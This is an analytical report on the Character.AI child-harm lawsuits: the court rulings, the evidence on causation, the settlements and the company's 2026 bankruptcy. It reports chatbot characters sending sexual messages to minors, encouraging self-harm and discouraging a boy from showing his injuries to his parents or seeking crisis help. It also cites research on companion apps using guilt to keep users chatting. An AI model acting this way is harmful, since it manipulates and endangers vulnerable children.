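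The second theory was aiding and abetting. Conway relied on allegations that Google's own researchers had identified dangers in LaMDA as support for the claim that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing. For substantial help, she pointed to the cloud services, which she said Google had tailored to Character.AI's needs. She contrasted them with the services Twitter made available to anyone, which were at issue in a 2023 Supreme Court case about the Islamic State.

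The finding on knowledge depended heavily on the early stage of the case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that the court could not consider evidence of any corrective measures taken after Google decided in 2021 not to release the model. Google could also have tried to show later that Character.AI had built its own model, so knowing about LaMDA's faults would not necessarily mean knowing about the app's.

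Conway found that the defendants had a duty to take care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She also allowed the claims for failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment to proceed. She rejected the idea that Google owed Garcia money simply for gaining access to a model trained on users' data, but the unjust enrichment claim survived because Garcia also alleged that Google had received Sewell's data.

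Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact and because the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell when his mother was not present. The second reason would not have applied to J.F., B.R., T.S. or Nina, whose parents were suing on their behalf for what the children had experienced. This may be why the lawyers kept the claim in the later suits.

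Conway also dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, but left Garcia free to sue it again. Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway denied their motions but let them refile after 90 days, so that Garcia's lawyers could gather evidence about the two men's control of Character.AI. Shazeer refiled, and Garcia's lawyers were opposing his new motion in September 2025.

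### Were the characters' messages protected speech?

Character.AI's broadest defense was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the characters' messages were speech that users had a right to receive. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia replied in March 2025 that a chatbot's predicted text was not speech and that, even if it was, the Constitution did not protect harmful messages like those her son had received.

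Conway agreed with Character.AI that it could defend its users' rights, and compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But the company still had to show that the messages were speech. It compared them to dialogue with video game characters and to posts on social media, both of which the Constitution protects. Conway said the company had not explained how they were similar in the ways that mattered. She noted that the Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas, not merely because they resemble books or films.

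Conway then turned to an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about how social media companies choose which posts to show. Barrett had asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to decide which ones those are. Conway thought the characters' messages were closer to that example than to an algorithm that carries out a person's decision. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the messages were speech.

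This left the question open. If the lawsuit had continued, Character.AI could have raised it again with evidence about how people had shaped the characters' replies.

Character.AI asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately. The free-speech organisation FIRE, which called her analysis "cursory", supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE argued that she had taken too narrow a view of speech and should not have relied on Barrett's opinion. It said AI output deserved the same protection as expression made with any other tool, and that without an immediate appeal the ruling might stand unreviewed for years.

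Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which joined a brief in the case, called the ruling a "punt", according to Bloomberg Government. She compared using a chatbot to playing a video game, since both are interactive, and cited the Supreme Court's 2011 decision striking down a ban on selling violent games to children. Her main fear was that the government would control the views chatbots express.

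Bergman, the families' lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that a chatbot is "on its own" once its makers set rough parameters. He said a programmer who writes an algorithm to promote a particular message expresses something, but a chatbot's makers do not choose its replies. He also called it "repugnant" to suggest that children have a constitutional right to sexual grooming by a machine.

The critics had a good point about whose rights were at stake. Conway accepted that readers have a right to receive speech, and quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment refers to "speech" and not "speakers", so it is unclear why protection should depend on whether a person at Character.AI had chosen the words. Barrett's example also concerned software that removes people's posts, which differs from software that writes a story with someone.

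FIRE's comparison with other tools is most convincing when a user directs a story and chooses what to keep. It is less convincing for the messages at the centre of these lawsuits, such as the sexual message that Juliana answered with "quit it". General protection for chatbot output would not necessarily cover such messages, so a court could have accepted much of the critics' argument and still allowed the families' claims about sexual content to go ahead.

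### How the ruling helped the other families

Bloomberg Law called Conway's decision the first of its kind. Four months later, the lawyers filed the Colorado and New York suits, which made many of the same allegations about the app's design and Google's role. By then, one federal judge had considered those allegations sufficient, and other judges could consider her reasoning.

But the judges in Texas, Colorado and New York did not have to follow it, because a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district. An appeals court's decision binds the trial courts in its circuit, but the four states are in four different federal circuits, so even a successful appeal by Garcia would not have bound the judges in the other three states.

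Conway had also applied Florida law to most of the claims. Another state might define a product differently or require different proof of aiding and abetting. Her First Amendment analysis would have been easier to apply in the other cases because the First Amendment is the same in every state, but she had left that question open.

The distinction between design and ideas would have affected the families differently. Nina's mother mainly blamed features that she said had made her daughter dependent, which fits Conway's description of a design defect. The lack of a crisis pop-up when Juliana wrote about suicide also fits that description. The parents of B.R. and T.S. could have argued that the app lacked age checks and filters. A.F. would have had more difficulty with the messages that criticised J.F.'s parents or his religion, because these were closer to opinions, and a filter that blocked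 them might also have blocked ordinary fiction.

### The Colorado and New York cases

The three suits filed in September 2025 had barely begun when the parties settled. Law360's page of news stories on the Peralta case lists one on the filing and one on the settlement, dated 7 January 2026, but none on a ruling in between. There are no reports of a motion to dismiss or to compel arbitration in any of the three cases, though the defendants may have filed motions that attracted no coverage.

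Character.AI would probably have sought arbitration in these cases too, since its terms had always required it. Nina's and T.S.'s cases would then have raised the same dispute about a minor's right to cancel the agreement. In its Texas motion, Character.AI had also cited a state court decision that anyone who brings a dead person's own claims is bound by an arbitration agreement that person accepted. The company could have used this decision against the survival claim brought by Juliana's parents. Their wrongful-death claim was for their own loss, so they had a stronger argument there that Juliana could not have given up their right to go to court.

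## How well does the evidence support the claim that the chatbots caused the harm?

To win at trial, each family would have had to prove that characters wrote the messages it described, that the child came to harm, and that the app caused the harm. The public evidence gets weaker at each step. The evidence is strong that characters wrote disturbing things to J.F. and Juliana, and fairly good that both children declined while using the app. It is plausible that the app contributed to what happened to J.F., Juliana and Nina, but nobody has proved it. For B.R. and T.S., most of the relevant evidence has never been public.

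### Did the characters write these messages?

Juliana's chats are the best documented, since two news organisations each read about 300 pages of them. Reporters saw mostly extracts of J.F.'s chats. Michigan Public credited the families' law firm with supplying the examples of chats from the app that it published. In its public statements about the four lawsuits, Character.AI did not say whether the messages were genuine.

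Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, cited more of Juliana's chats when he sued Character.AI in January 2026. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Hero told her how much it loved her, and a character called Cyno described violent and abusive sexual acts. But the state took these chats from her parents' complaint, so they do not independently confirm her parents' account.

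The public has seen five of Nina's messages and none of B.R.'s or T.S.'s, but journalists' tests make these families' accounts easier to believe. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that, shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. These characters were often described as offering "suicide prevention", but they drew users into role play that romanticised suicide. When the tester wanted help from a human, one character replied as if offended and discouraged contact with a crisis line. J.F. had received a similar reply when he planned to show his parents his injuries.

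By contrast, another reporter (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*) tried the app and could not reproduce the kind of messages that Kentucky had described. This is weak evidence against the families' claims, because by then the company had stopped minors from having open-ended chats and added crisis tools, and a language model can answer the same message differently each time.

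Character.AI's records could have resolved most of this. They would presumably show when each message was sent, whether the user had rewritten it, and which messages came before and after it. The families could have demanded these records in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

### Did the children get worse after they started using the app?

| Child | Chats seen by the public or reporters | Evidence about timing | Child's own words | Most useful missing record |
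|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.F. | Screenshots chosen by his parents and lawyers | Parents describe a decline within months; the quoted chats have no dates | Messages to characters | Dates of the chats, and any conversations on his iPad |
| B.R. | None | Mother estimated almost two years of use; the known account was two months old | None | Any earlier account |
| Juliana | More than 300 pages | Less than three months from download to death | Messages, journals and a final note | Full conversations with characters other than Hero |
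| Nina | Five messages | Suicide attempt soon after her mother blocked the app | Five words of a note, and a message that she wanted to die | The rest of the note, and the date of that message |
| T.S. | None | Parents found the app in August 2025; no start date | None | Dates of the chats, and the age she gave |

Juliana's messages are the best evidence of a decline. They began with school and friends and became steadily darker. She wrote them at the time, so they aren't distorted by hindsight, whereas a parent looking back after a crisis may remember the changes that fit the explanation and forget earlier ones. However, the messages only show how she felt while she was on the app.

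It is unclear whether J.F. started using the app before he began to change, in about the summer of 2023. If the account created on 1 July was his first, he may have started only weeks before the change, or even after it. If he had an earlier account, the app came first, as his mother believed. The dates of his first conversations would matter more than any other fact in his case.

The same problem is more serious for B.R. The app could not have caused behaviour that began before her known account existed, unless she was already using it some other way, such as through an older account or on a friend's phone.

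For Nina, the order of events fits her mother's claim about dependence. For T.S., there is no public timeline to test.

### What else could explain what happened?

J.F. had already struggled at school and found it hard to make friends. Juliana already had mild anxiety, and friends were leaving her out. These problems don't explain why both children got so much worse in the second half of 2023. But both were at an age when depression often begins, and some teenagers decline this quickly with no chatbot involved.

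Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024) quotes the Texas families' claim that the app's data and design favoured "overtly sensational and violent responses". Even if that is true of the app in general, it would not show how much J.F.'s earlier problems contributed to the harm.

A lonely child may turn to a chatbot because it is always available. The child's loneliness and time on the app would then rise together, even if the app had no effect. Shazeer expected lonely people to use the app. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, he said in January 2023 that it would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed".

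This explanation fits the start of Juliana's chats, since she already felt isolated. It fits A.F.'s account of J.F. less well, because she described him as close to his family and active at church until that summer. Both explanations can also be true, since a child might start using the app because of loneliness and then become lonelier by spending less time with people.

J.F.'s worst outbursts came when his parents cut his screen time or took his phone, and many families fight over devices without a chatbot being involved. But characters repeatedly told him that the limits were abusive, so it is hard to separate the effects of the conflict from those of the app. In Nina's case, her mother's own explanation already includes the block on the app, so the block isn't an alternative explanation.

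Some suicide attempts among children who used the app would be expected by coincidence. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) gives some idea of how many children used it. In the 2023 survey of high school students by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about one in ten reported a suicide attempt in the previous year. Even if only 210,000 of the 2.1 million accounts belonged to different children of high-school age, about 20,000 of those children would be expected to report an attempt in a typical year, with or without the app.

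The fact that a child used Character.AI and then attempted suicide is weak evidence by itself, but the families had more. J.F. said the app had taught him to harm himself, Nina wrote about the bots in her note, and Juliana told Hero about her plans. These details connect the app to each crisis, though what Juliana said shows only that she confided in Hero, and a child in crisis might confide in anyone who answered.

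Other online activity is harder to rule out. Juliana also posted on Discord and TikTok, and she may have learned about reality shifting from online forums. J.F.'s parents allowed no social media, which makes this explanation less likely for him.

### What does research on companion chatbots show?

Much of the outside evidence comes from adults who posed as teenagers and recorded what the characters wrote. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, published a risk assessment of Character.AI in April 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General quoted it as finding that the characters were designed to create emotional bonds but lacked effective safeguards. It also found that teenagers could easily get explicit sexual role play, especially by voice, and that some characters claimed to be real despite the notice on the screen. The group concluded that companion apps posed "unacceptable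 risks" to minors.

Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, ran a larger test that year. Adult researchers using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking with characters and counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. This is good evidence that a child could encounter harmful material quickly. But the researchers were looking for it and decided what counted as harmful, so the rate for an ordinary child could be much lower.

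These tests measured the app's output and did not track whether any children became ill. They help B.R.'s and T.S.'s parents most, because those parents complained mainly about the content itself.

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had used AI companions and 52% used them at least a few times a month. About a third had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI companion instead of a person, and 12% used them for emotional or mental health support. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 38% of students agreed that it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents.

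The surveys measure how many teenagers use AI companions, but not how the companions affect them. If most teenagers have used one and few have had a crisis like J.F.'s, using one is not enough to cause such a crisis. The app could still be dangerous for a small, vulnerable group, and a survey of all teenagers might not detect that.

Studies of well-being have mostly involved adults. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao, Hancock and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and analysed chats that 244 of them donated. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the characters for companionship, and those who did so had lower well-being, particularly if they used the app heavily and disclosed a lot about themselves. This correlation, measured at a single point in time, fits the families' theory, but it could also mean that unhappy people seek out companions.

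In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. These assignments had small or inconsistent effects. People who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so this part of the experiment also shows only a correlation.

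The best experimental support for the families concerns users' attention, not their mental health. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps, including Character.AI, responded when users said goodbye. (Lead researcher Julian De Freitas is not Character.AI's co-founder, Daniel De Freitas.) More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or fear of missing out. In experiments with adults, such replies made people stay and send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye.

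That evidence supports the claim that a chatbot's wording can keep someone talking, but it does not show that a child who stays longer becomes suicidal. Researchers could not ethically assign depressed 13-year-olds to months of unfiltered chats with characters, so there will probably never be direct experimental proof.

A natural experiment might give better evidence of whether the chatbots caused harm. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and researchers could compare how heavy and light users fared before and after. They would need the company's records, and would have to account for children who lied about their age and check for short-term harm from the sudden loss of access.

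### What did Kentucky allege from the company's records?

Kentucky sued Character.AI, Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, but not Google, in state court on 8 January 2026, the same week the families' settlement was reported. The state accused the defendants of breaking consumer-protection and data laws and asked for civil penalties and an order to make the app safe. Its main deception argument was that the company called the app safe while holding information about the risks that was unavailable to outsiders.

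The public version of the Kentucky Attorney General's January complaint had large passages blacked out. The Attorney General alleged that the company tracked American users by age group, including those who had said they were minors and "children under 13", but the details that followed were hidden. One paragraph appears to count chat threads on some subject, but both the number and the subject were removed.

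Coleman filed a full version on 7 October. Horwitz (2026), reporting for Reuters, described several of the newly visible examples, which the state dated to 2025. One character insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and gave them dangerous dieting advice. Another encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a character had called them "just a kid who have mental illness" and urged them to kill themselves.

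According to the January version, the help centre answered that email with an automated message saying it would look into the report. A minor sent another complaint that June. The state argued that neither complaint should have been necessary if the protections Character.AI announced in late 2024 had worked.

The email is valuable because it appears to be a real user's complaint from before the state sued. It also suggests the company received at least one direct warning after announcing its new protections. An automated reply does not prove that nobody read the email later.

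The chats are harder to interpret because, as Horwitz noted, it was unclear how they had been produced. A user may have pushed a character towards these replies, or an investigator may have been testing it. The state said that some of the users were children but did not give everyone's age. Horwitz's report also has no figures for how many minors used the app or how often self-harm came up, so the examples show that such messages occurred but not how common they were.

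Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. In January a spokesperson had said it was reviewing the allegations and that users' safety was its "highest priority", according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chats for under-18s. The state's complaint had already alleged that children could still get around the restriction by entering a false birth date. Google again denied any role in developing Character.AI's products.

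Kentucky's examples add little support to the claims about J.F. and Juliana, whose known conversations ended in 2023. A warning in March 2025 cannot show what the company knew two years earlier. The examples are more relevant to T.S.'s case. If she was using the app in 2025, they make it more likely that the new filters could have failed her too.

Kentucky also had less to prove than the families, because a state seeking penalties for deceptive practices generally does not have to show that the product caused a particular child's illness. It could win without proving that the characters had caused what happened to any of the five children.

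The chat records could still help show whether the chatbots caused the harm, if they survive. They are now part of the bankruptcy. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have objected to the planned sale of users' data. Deleting the chats would protect children's privacy but destroy much of the best evidence about how the app affected them.

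### How would a court have decided?

Because these were civil cases, the families would have had to show a jury that the app more likely than not caused the harm, which is a lower standard than scientific certainty. They would have needed expert witnesses, because jurors can't be expected to know how a chatbot affects a depressed teenager.

In federal court, the judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough before a jury hears the testimony. The Supreme Court set out this role in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993. An expert would usually have to address both whether a companion chatbot can cause this kind of harm (general causation) and whether it did so in this child (specific causation).

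The families who alleged self-harm or suicide would have had difficulty proving general causation. Their experts could have cited the studies above and a 2025 health advisory, quoted by the Kentucky Attorney General, in which the American Psychological Association warned that adolescents may struggle to tell simulated empathy from real understanding. The defendants would have answered that none of this showed that chatbots cause suicide in children. A judge might still have allowed the evidence, since courts do not always require large studies of rare injuries, but the families could have lost at this point.

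To assess specific causation, a psychiatrist would have compared possible causes using medical and school records, interviews and the full chats. After a suicide, this is called a psychological autopsy. The method depends on the quality of the records, and an expert who argued only that the child used the app and then got worse would have risked exclusion. Juliana's parents were in the strongest position on specific causation because she left so much writing.

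Courts often ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which is the phrase New York juries use. Texas also requires proof that the harm would not have happened without that conduct. Under either test, the app did not have to be the only cause. A defendant is generally liable even if the injured person was easier to hurt than most, so Character.AI could not have escaped liability merely by showing that J.F.'s earlier difficulties had made him vulnerable. It could have argued that those difficulties would have led to the same result anyway.

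In Juliana's case, the defendants would probably also have argued that suicide breaks the causal chain. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a deliberate act that relieves earlier wrongdoers of responsibility. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental condition that led to it. In *Fuller v. Preis* (1974), New York's highest court let a jury blame a car accident for a surgeon's suicide seven months later. That ruling helps Nina's mother more than Juliana's parents, whose case was in Colorado.

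In 2002, Colorado's federal court rejected a related claim in *Sanders v. Acclaim Entertainment*, in which the family of a teacher killed at Columbine High School sued companies that made violent video games and a film. The judge held that the companies could not have foreseen the killings and that the killers' own acts broke the causal chain. Juliana's parents had a good argument that their case was different, because a game company could not have known what one player was planning, whereas Juliana told Hero 55 times that she was suicidal, in messages that passed through Character.AI's system.

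That answer works best for the claim that the company failed to help her. Her parents would have had to prove only that a safer app would probably have prevented her death, not that Hero made her suicidal. This would still be difficult, because a link to a crisis line might not have changed her mind, and she could have dismissed it and kept typing, as reporters later did. The argument is stronger for an alert to her parents. Montoya had already booked a therapist, and she would very probably have sought emergency care at once if she had known what her daughter was writing.

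J.F.'s mother could have made a similar argument about the character that discouraged him from showing his injuries to his parents. An expert could have explained what earlier treatment might have achieved, even without establishing what first made him ill.

The parents of B.R. and T.S. had a simpler case on causation because they said the sexual conversations were themselves harmful. If the company's records showed that characters had sent such messages to girls of 11 and 13, few jurors would have needed a study to accept that the app had exposed the girls to harm. The experts would then have disagreed mainly about how serious and lasting the effects were.

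## What did the January 2026 agreements settle, and what has happened since?

In January 2026 Garcia and the families in the four other lawsuits agreed in principle to settle all their claims against Character.AI, its founders and Google. Nobody has published the terms. Garcia's case closed at once, and the Colorado families had signed final agreements by the end of July. But there is no public report that a judge has approved a settlement for any of the living children. On 12 October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, which could affect money it still owed the families and money it had recently paid them.

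### The filings of 6 and 7 January

The Texas parties were among the first to file, asking the court in Marshall on Tuesday 6 January to stay the case because they had settled, according to Mealey's. By Thursday, parties in the other three states had filed similar motions, MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) reported.

In Florida, the parties had agreed on the main terms through mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides negotiate but cannot force a result on them. They had not yet signed a contract and wanted time to "draft, finalize, and execute formal settlement documents", according to a notice quoted by ArcaMax.

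*Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's case late on Wednesday 7 January. This went further than the parties had asked. They then had 90 days to finish the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The lawsuit was therefore dismissed rather than paused, with a deadline of about 7 April that applied only in Florida. Reports of the motions in Texas, Colorado and New York do not say how long a stay the parties wanted.

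Duffy reported that Garcia's agreement covered Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google, and that the same defendants settled the other four cases. Google had always denied designing or managing the app. Settling does not contradict that denial, because a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial or the disclosure of internal documents. Google had some reason to worry about both after Conway allowed most of the claims against it to proceed.

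### What the terms might include

The court papers disclosed no terms, according to the Associated Press (2026). Character.AI, Google and the families' lawyers declined to comment when Tiku asked. It is therefore unclear how much each family was to receive, how the defendants would divide the cost, and whether Character.AI promised to change the app.

The Texas families and Juliana's parents did not get their most far-reaching demand, a court order taking the app offline. CBS News reported that the company was still operating when it filed for bankruptcy nine months after the agreements.

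The settlements also left the main legal questions open. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Tiku that the settlements could prevent clear rulings on when an AI company is liable for its models' output. Conway's May 2025 order remains the only detailed decision in the five cases, and no appeals court will now review it.

By settling, each side avoided a serious risk. The families who alleged self-harm or suicide might have failed to prove causation, and the defendants might have faced a jury that had just read Juliana's messages to Hero. But no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product or whether its messages are speech, so later plaintiffs will have to argue the same points again.

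Legislatures may answer some of the questions the settlements left open. Garcia worked with California state senator Steve Padilla on a bill that gives families the right to sue chatbot operators that fail to make their products safe. It became law in October 2025, three months before she settled.

### Why some settlements needed a judge's approval

Children need a judge to approve the terms of a settlement, which adults usually don't. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Petition to Approve Settlement and Compromise of Minor's Claim* (2026), from an unrelated case, describes a "special duty" to protect the interests of minors who are parties to a lawsuit. The duty comes from Rule 17(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which also applies in Texas, Colorado and New York, though the approval procedure varies.

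The judge's role is to protect the child from a bad settlement, because a parent may be exhausted by the case, short of money or afraid of a trial, and the lawyers normally take a share of the payment. The judge looks at how much the child will receive after fees and whether that amount is reasonable for the injury. Courts often require the money to go into a restricted account or an annuity that starts paying when the child is an adult.

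A judge's approval also protects the defendants. In the Texas case, the mothers had relied on the rule that a minor can cancel a contract, and the same rule could undo a settlement. Without approval, Character.AI and Google might have paid B.R.'s family and then faced a new lawsuit from her when she turned 18.

B.R., T.S. and Nina were still minors in January 2026, but J.F. had almost certainly turned 18, since he was 17 when his mother sued on 9 December 2024. He could probably sign for himself, unless his illness had left him legally unable to manage his own affairs, in which case Rule 17(c) would still have protected him.

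Juliana's parents were adults suing for their own loss, so they could settle their wrongful-death claim themselves, as Garcia could. The survival claim was Juliana's own, so the representative of her estate would normally have to settle it. That might involve a probate court, but there was no living child whose future interests a judge had to protect.

The Associated Press wrote that judges still had to approve the agreements. That was true for the three younger children but probably not for all five cases, since Conway dismissed Garcia's on the day the report appeared.

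### How far each settlement got

| Child | Latest reported step | Did the child's age require a judge's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer (Garcia's case) | Case dismissed on 7 January 2026, with 90 days to finish the settlement | No |
| J.F. | Joint motion for a stay, 6 January 2026 | Probably not, as he had turned 18 |
| B.R. | The same motion | Yes |
| Juliana Peralta | Agreement signed by 31 July 2026 | No |
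| T.S. | Agreement signed by 31 July 2026 | Yes |
| Nina | Motion for a stay, reported on 8 January 2026 | Yes |

The most recent news is from Colorado, where the parties told the judges at the end of July that they had signed settlement agreements and were "awaiting necessary judicial approvals of a minor settlement", according to MLex. The singular "settlement" is consistent with a settlement for T.S., the only living child in the two Colorado cases. If so, Juliana's parents may have been waiting only for T.S.'s family, or they may already have received their money.

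Less is known about the Texas and New York cases. In June 2026, the January settlement was still the latest item on Law360's news pages for the Texas case, *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*, and for Nina's case. This is weak evidence that the cases were still open, because a routine dismissal might not produce a news story.

By early December 2026 there was no published report of a judge approving a settlement or dismissing a case in any of the four lawsuits, though some may have ended without being reported. The dates would matter to the families because a settlement completed and paid by early summer is much safer from the bankruptcy than one still waiting for a judge in October.

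### The joint statement

Nearly a week after the settlements became public, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center released a joint statement, which Duffy quoted. They said they would keep working together on young people's safety and that the families would "continue their education and advocacy efforts". They also said the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety and teenagers over the past year, and would push the rest of the industry to adopt similar standards.

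Four months earlier, the same law firm had accused the company of designing a product that sexually abused children. The praise is not good evidence that the app had become safe, because parties often negotiate such statements as part of a settlement, and this one came from the company and the law firm, not the parents. Montoya had said she wanted the company to admit wrongdoing, but it did not do so in the passages Duffy quoted.

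The agreements evidently left the families some freedom to speak publicly. Montoya later criticised Colorado's chatbot bill in 2026, saying that the law protected AI companies. She may still have accepted limits on discussing her own case or the payment, as people who settle often do.

Google took no part in the statement and did not respond to Duffy's request for comment.

### The under-18 chat ban came first

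Character.AI made its biggest change to the app before the settlements. On 29 October 2025, ten weeks before the first filings, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reported that the company also planned a separate version of the app for teenagers.

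The company said it made the decision at least partly because regulators had asked about what teenagers might encounter in the chats. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, affect children.

The lawsuits probably contributed to the ban as well. All five were pending, and A.F. and Garcia had testified to the Senate the month before. Bergman, the families' lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company "take responsibility in this manner". The two sides may already have been negotiating, but there is no evidence that the ban was part of a deal.

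A later document suggests that the company did not promise the families it would keep the ban. In October 2026, state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the ban was voluntary and that the company or any buyer could reverse it at any time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A promise to the families would have made the ban an obligation. The states may not have seen the confidential agreements, but they had spent months negotiating with the company over the same subjects.

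The states also said that the ban did not cover a feature called Stories and applied only to users whom the company correctly identified as minors. Although the ban came too late for the five children in the four lawsuits, the second gap is important for other children like J.F., who had signed up under a false name, and B.R., whose mother presumed that she had given an older age.

### Why Character.AI filed for bankruptcy

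Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (No. 26-11603). It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported.

Character.AI said in its bankruptcy filings that legal costs had contributed to its failure but that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

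The figures in Adams's declaration to the court support this. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats them from Koebler's report. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It cut costs by renting cheaper processors, adapting freely available models instead of building its own, and reducing its staff, and it added advertising and in-app purchases. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

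The Texas families warned in 2024 that Google's deal would leave Character.AI only a shell. It was more than a shell, since it lasted 26 months after the deal and tried several new sources of income. But the families were right to doubt that it could pay large damages on its own.

It is unclear whether Character.AI still owed the families anything when it filed for bankruptcy. Neither Koebler nor Bot Mutiny mentions the settlements in describing Adams's declaration. The company told the court that "potential litigation related liabilities" had contributed to its difficulties, but that could refer to Kentucky's lawsuit, to claims by other families or to the settlements themselves. It also said its list of creditors and others entitled to notice included more than 200 parties. As of mid-October it had not filed its schedules, the detailed lists of what a bankrupt company owns and owes. Those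 might show whether it owed the families anything, though courts normally keep children's names out of the public versions.

### Who is buying the company

Before it filed, Character.AI had lined up Disney as its first bidder. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company held. The year before, Disney had demanded that Character.AI stop using its copyrighted characters. Disney did not offer to take over the app, so the company still needed a buyer for it.

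Two days after the filing, in a notice of 14 October, dozens of state attorneys general said that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", Bot Mutiny reported. They wanted a buyer to check users' ages by more than the birth date they enter, restrict minors' open-ended chats, remove characters that pose as therapists or doctors, and let all users delete their data before the sale. They also wanted limits on training models with people's chats.

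Several of these conditions resemble what the Texas families had asked for in 2024. The settlements covered only the families' own claims, so the states were free to pursue the same issues. Several states had begun investigating after Garcia sued, and they told the court they had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before it went bankrupt.

At a hearing on 30 October the judge indicated that he would overrule the states' objections, and on 4 November he approved bidding procedures for the sale that did not include their conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The next day the company filed a 48-page model contract for buyers of the assets Disney did not want. The contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set. The judge could still impose some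 of them when he decides whether to approve the sale.

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for the app, at $10 million. The company wanted to keep its backer secret, but the judge required disclosure, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. By then 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that families "never imagined those conversations could be auctioned off to the highest bidder".

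The auction took place in early December. Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of the bid is cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. The judge will consider both sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

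Character.AI denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer", saying that accounts and chat histories would move with the app so that people could keep using them. It also said that no under-18 accounts or their associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs. This is a concession to the states, but it depends on the company knowing which users are under 18, and the states had already warned that it had probably recorded many children as adults. The company did not say in the announcement what it would do with the excluded accounts.

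The Texas families had asked the court to make the defendants delete any model built with children's data. Character.AI still had AI models to include in the sale, so it apparently did not agree in the settlements to delete all its models. But it had switched to adapting other developers' models, and it may have retired those it trained on chats from 2023 simply to save money.

### What the bankruptcy means for a family

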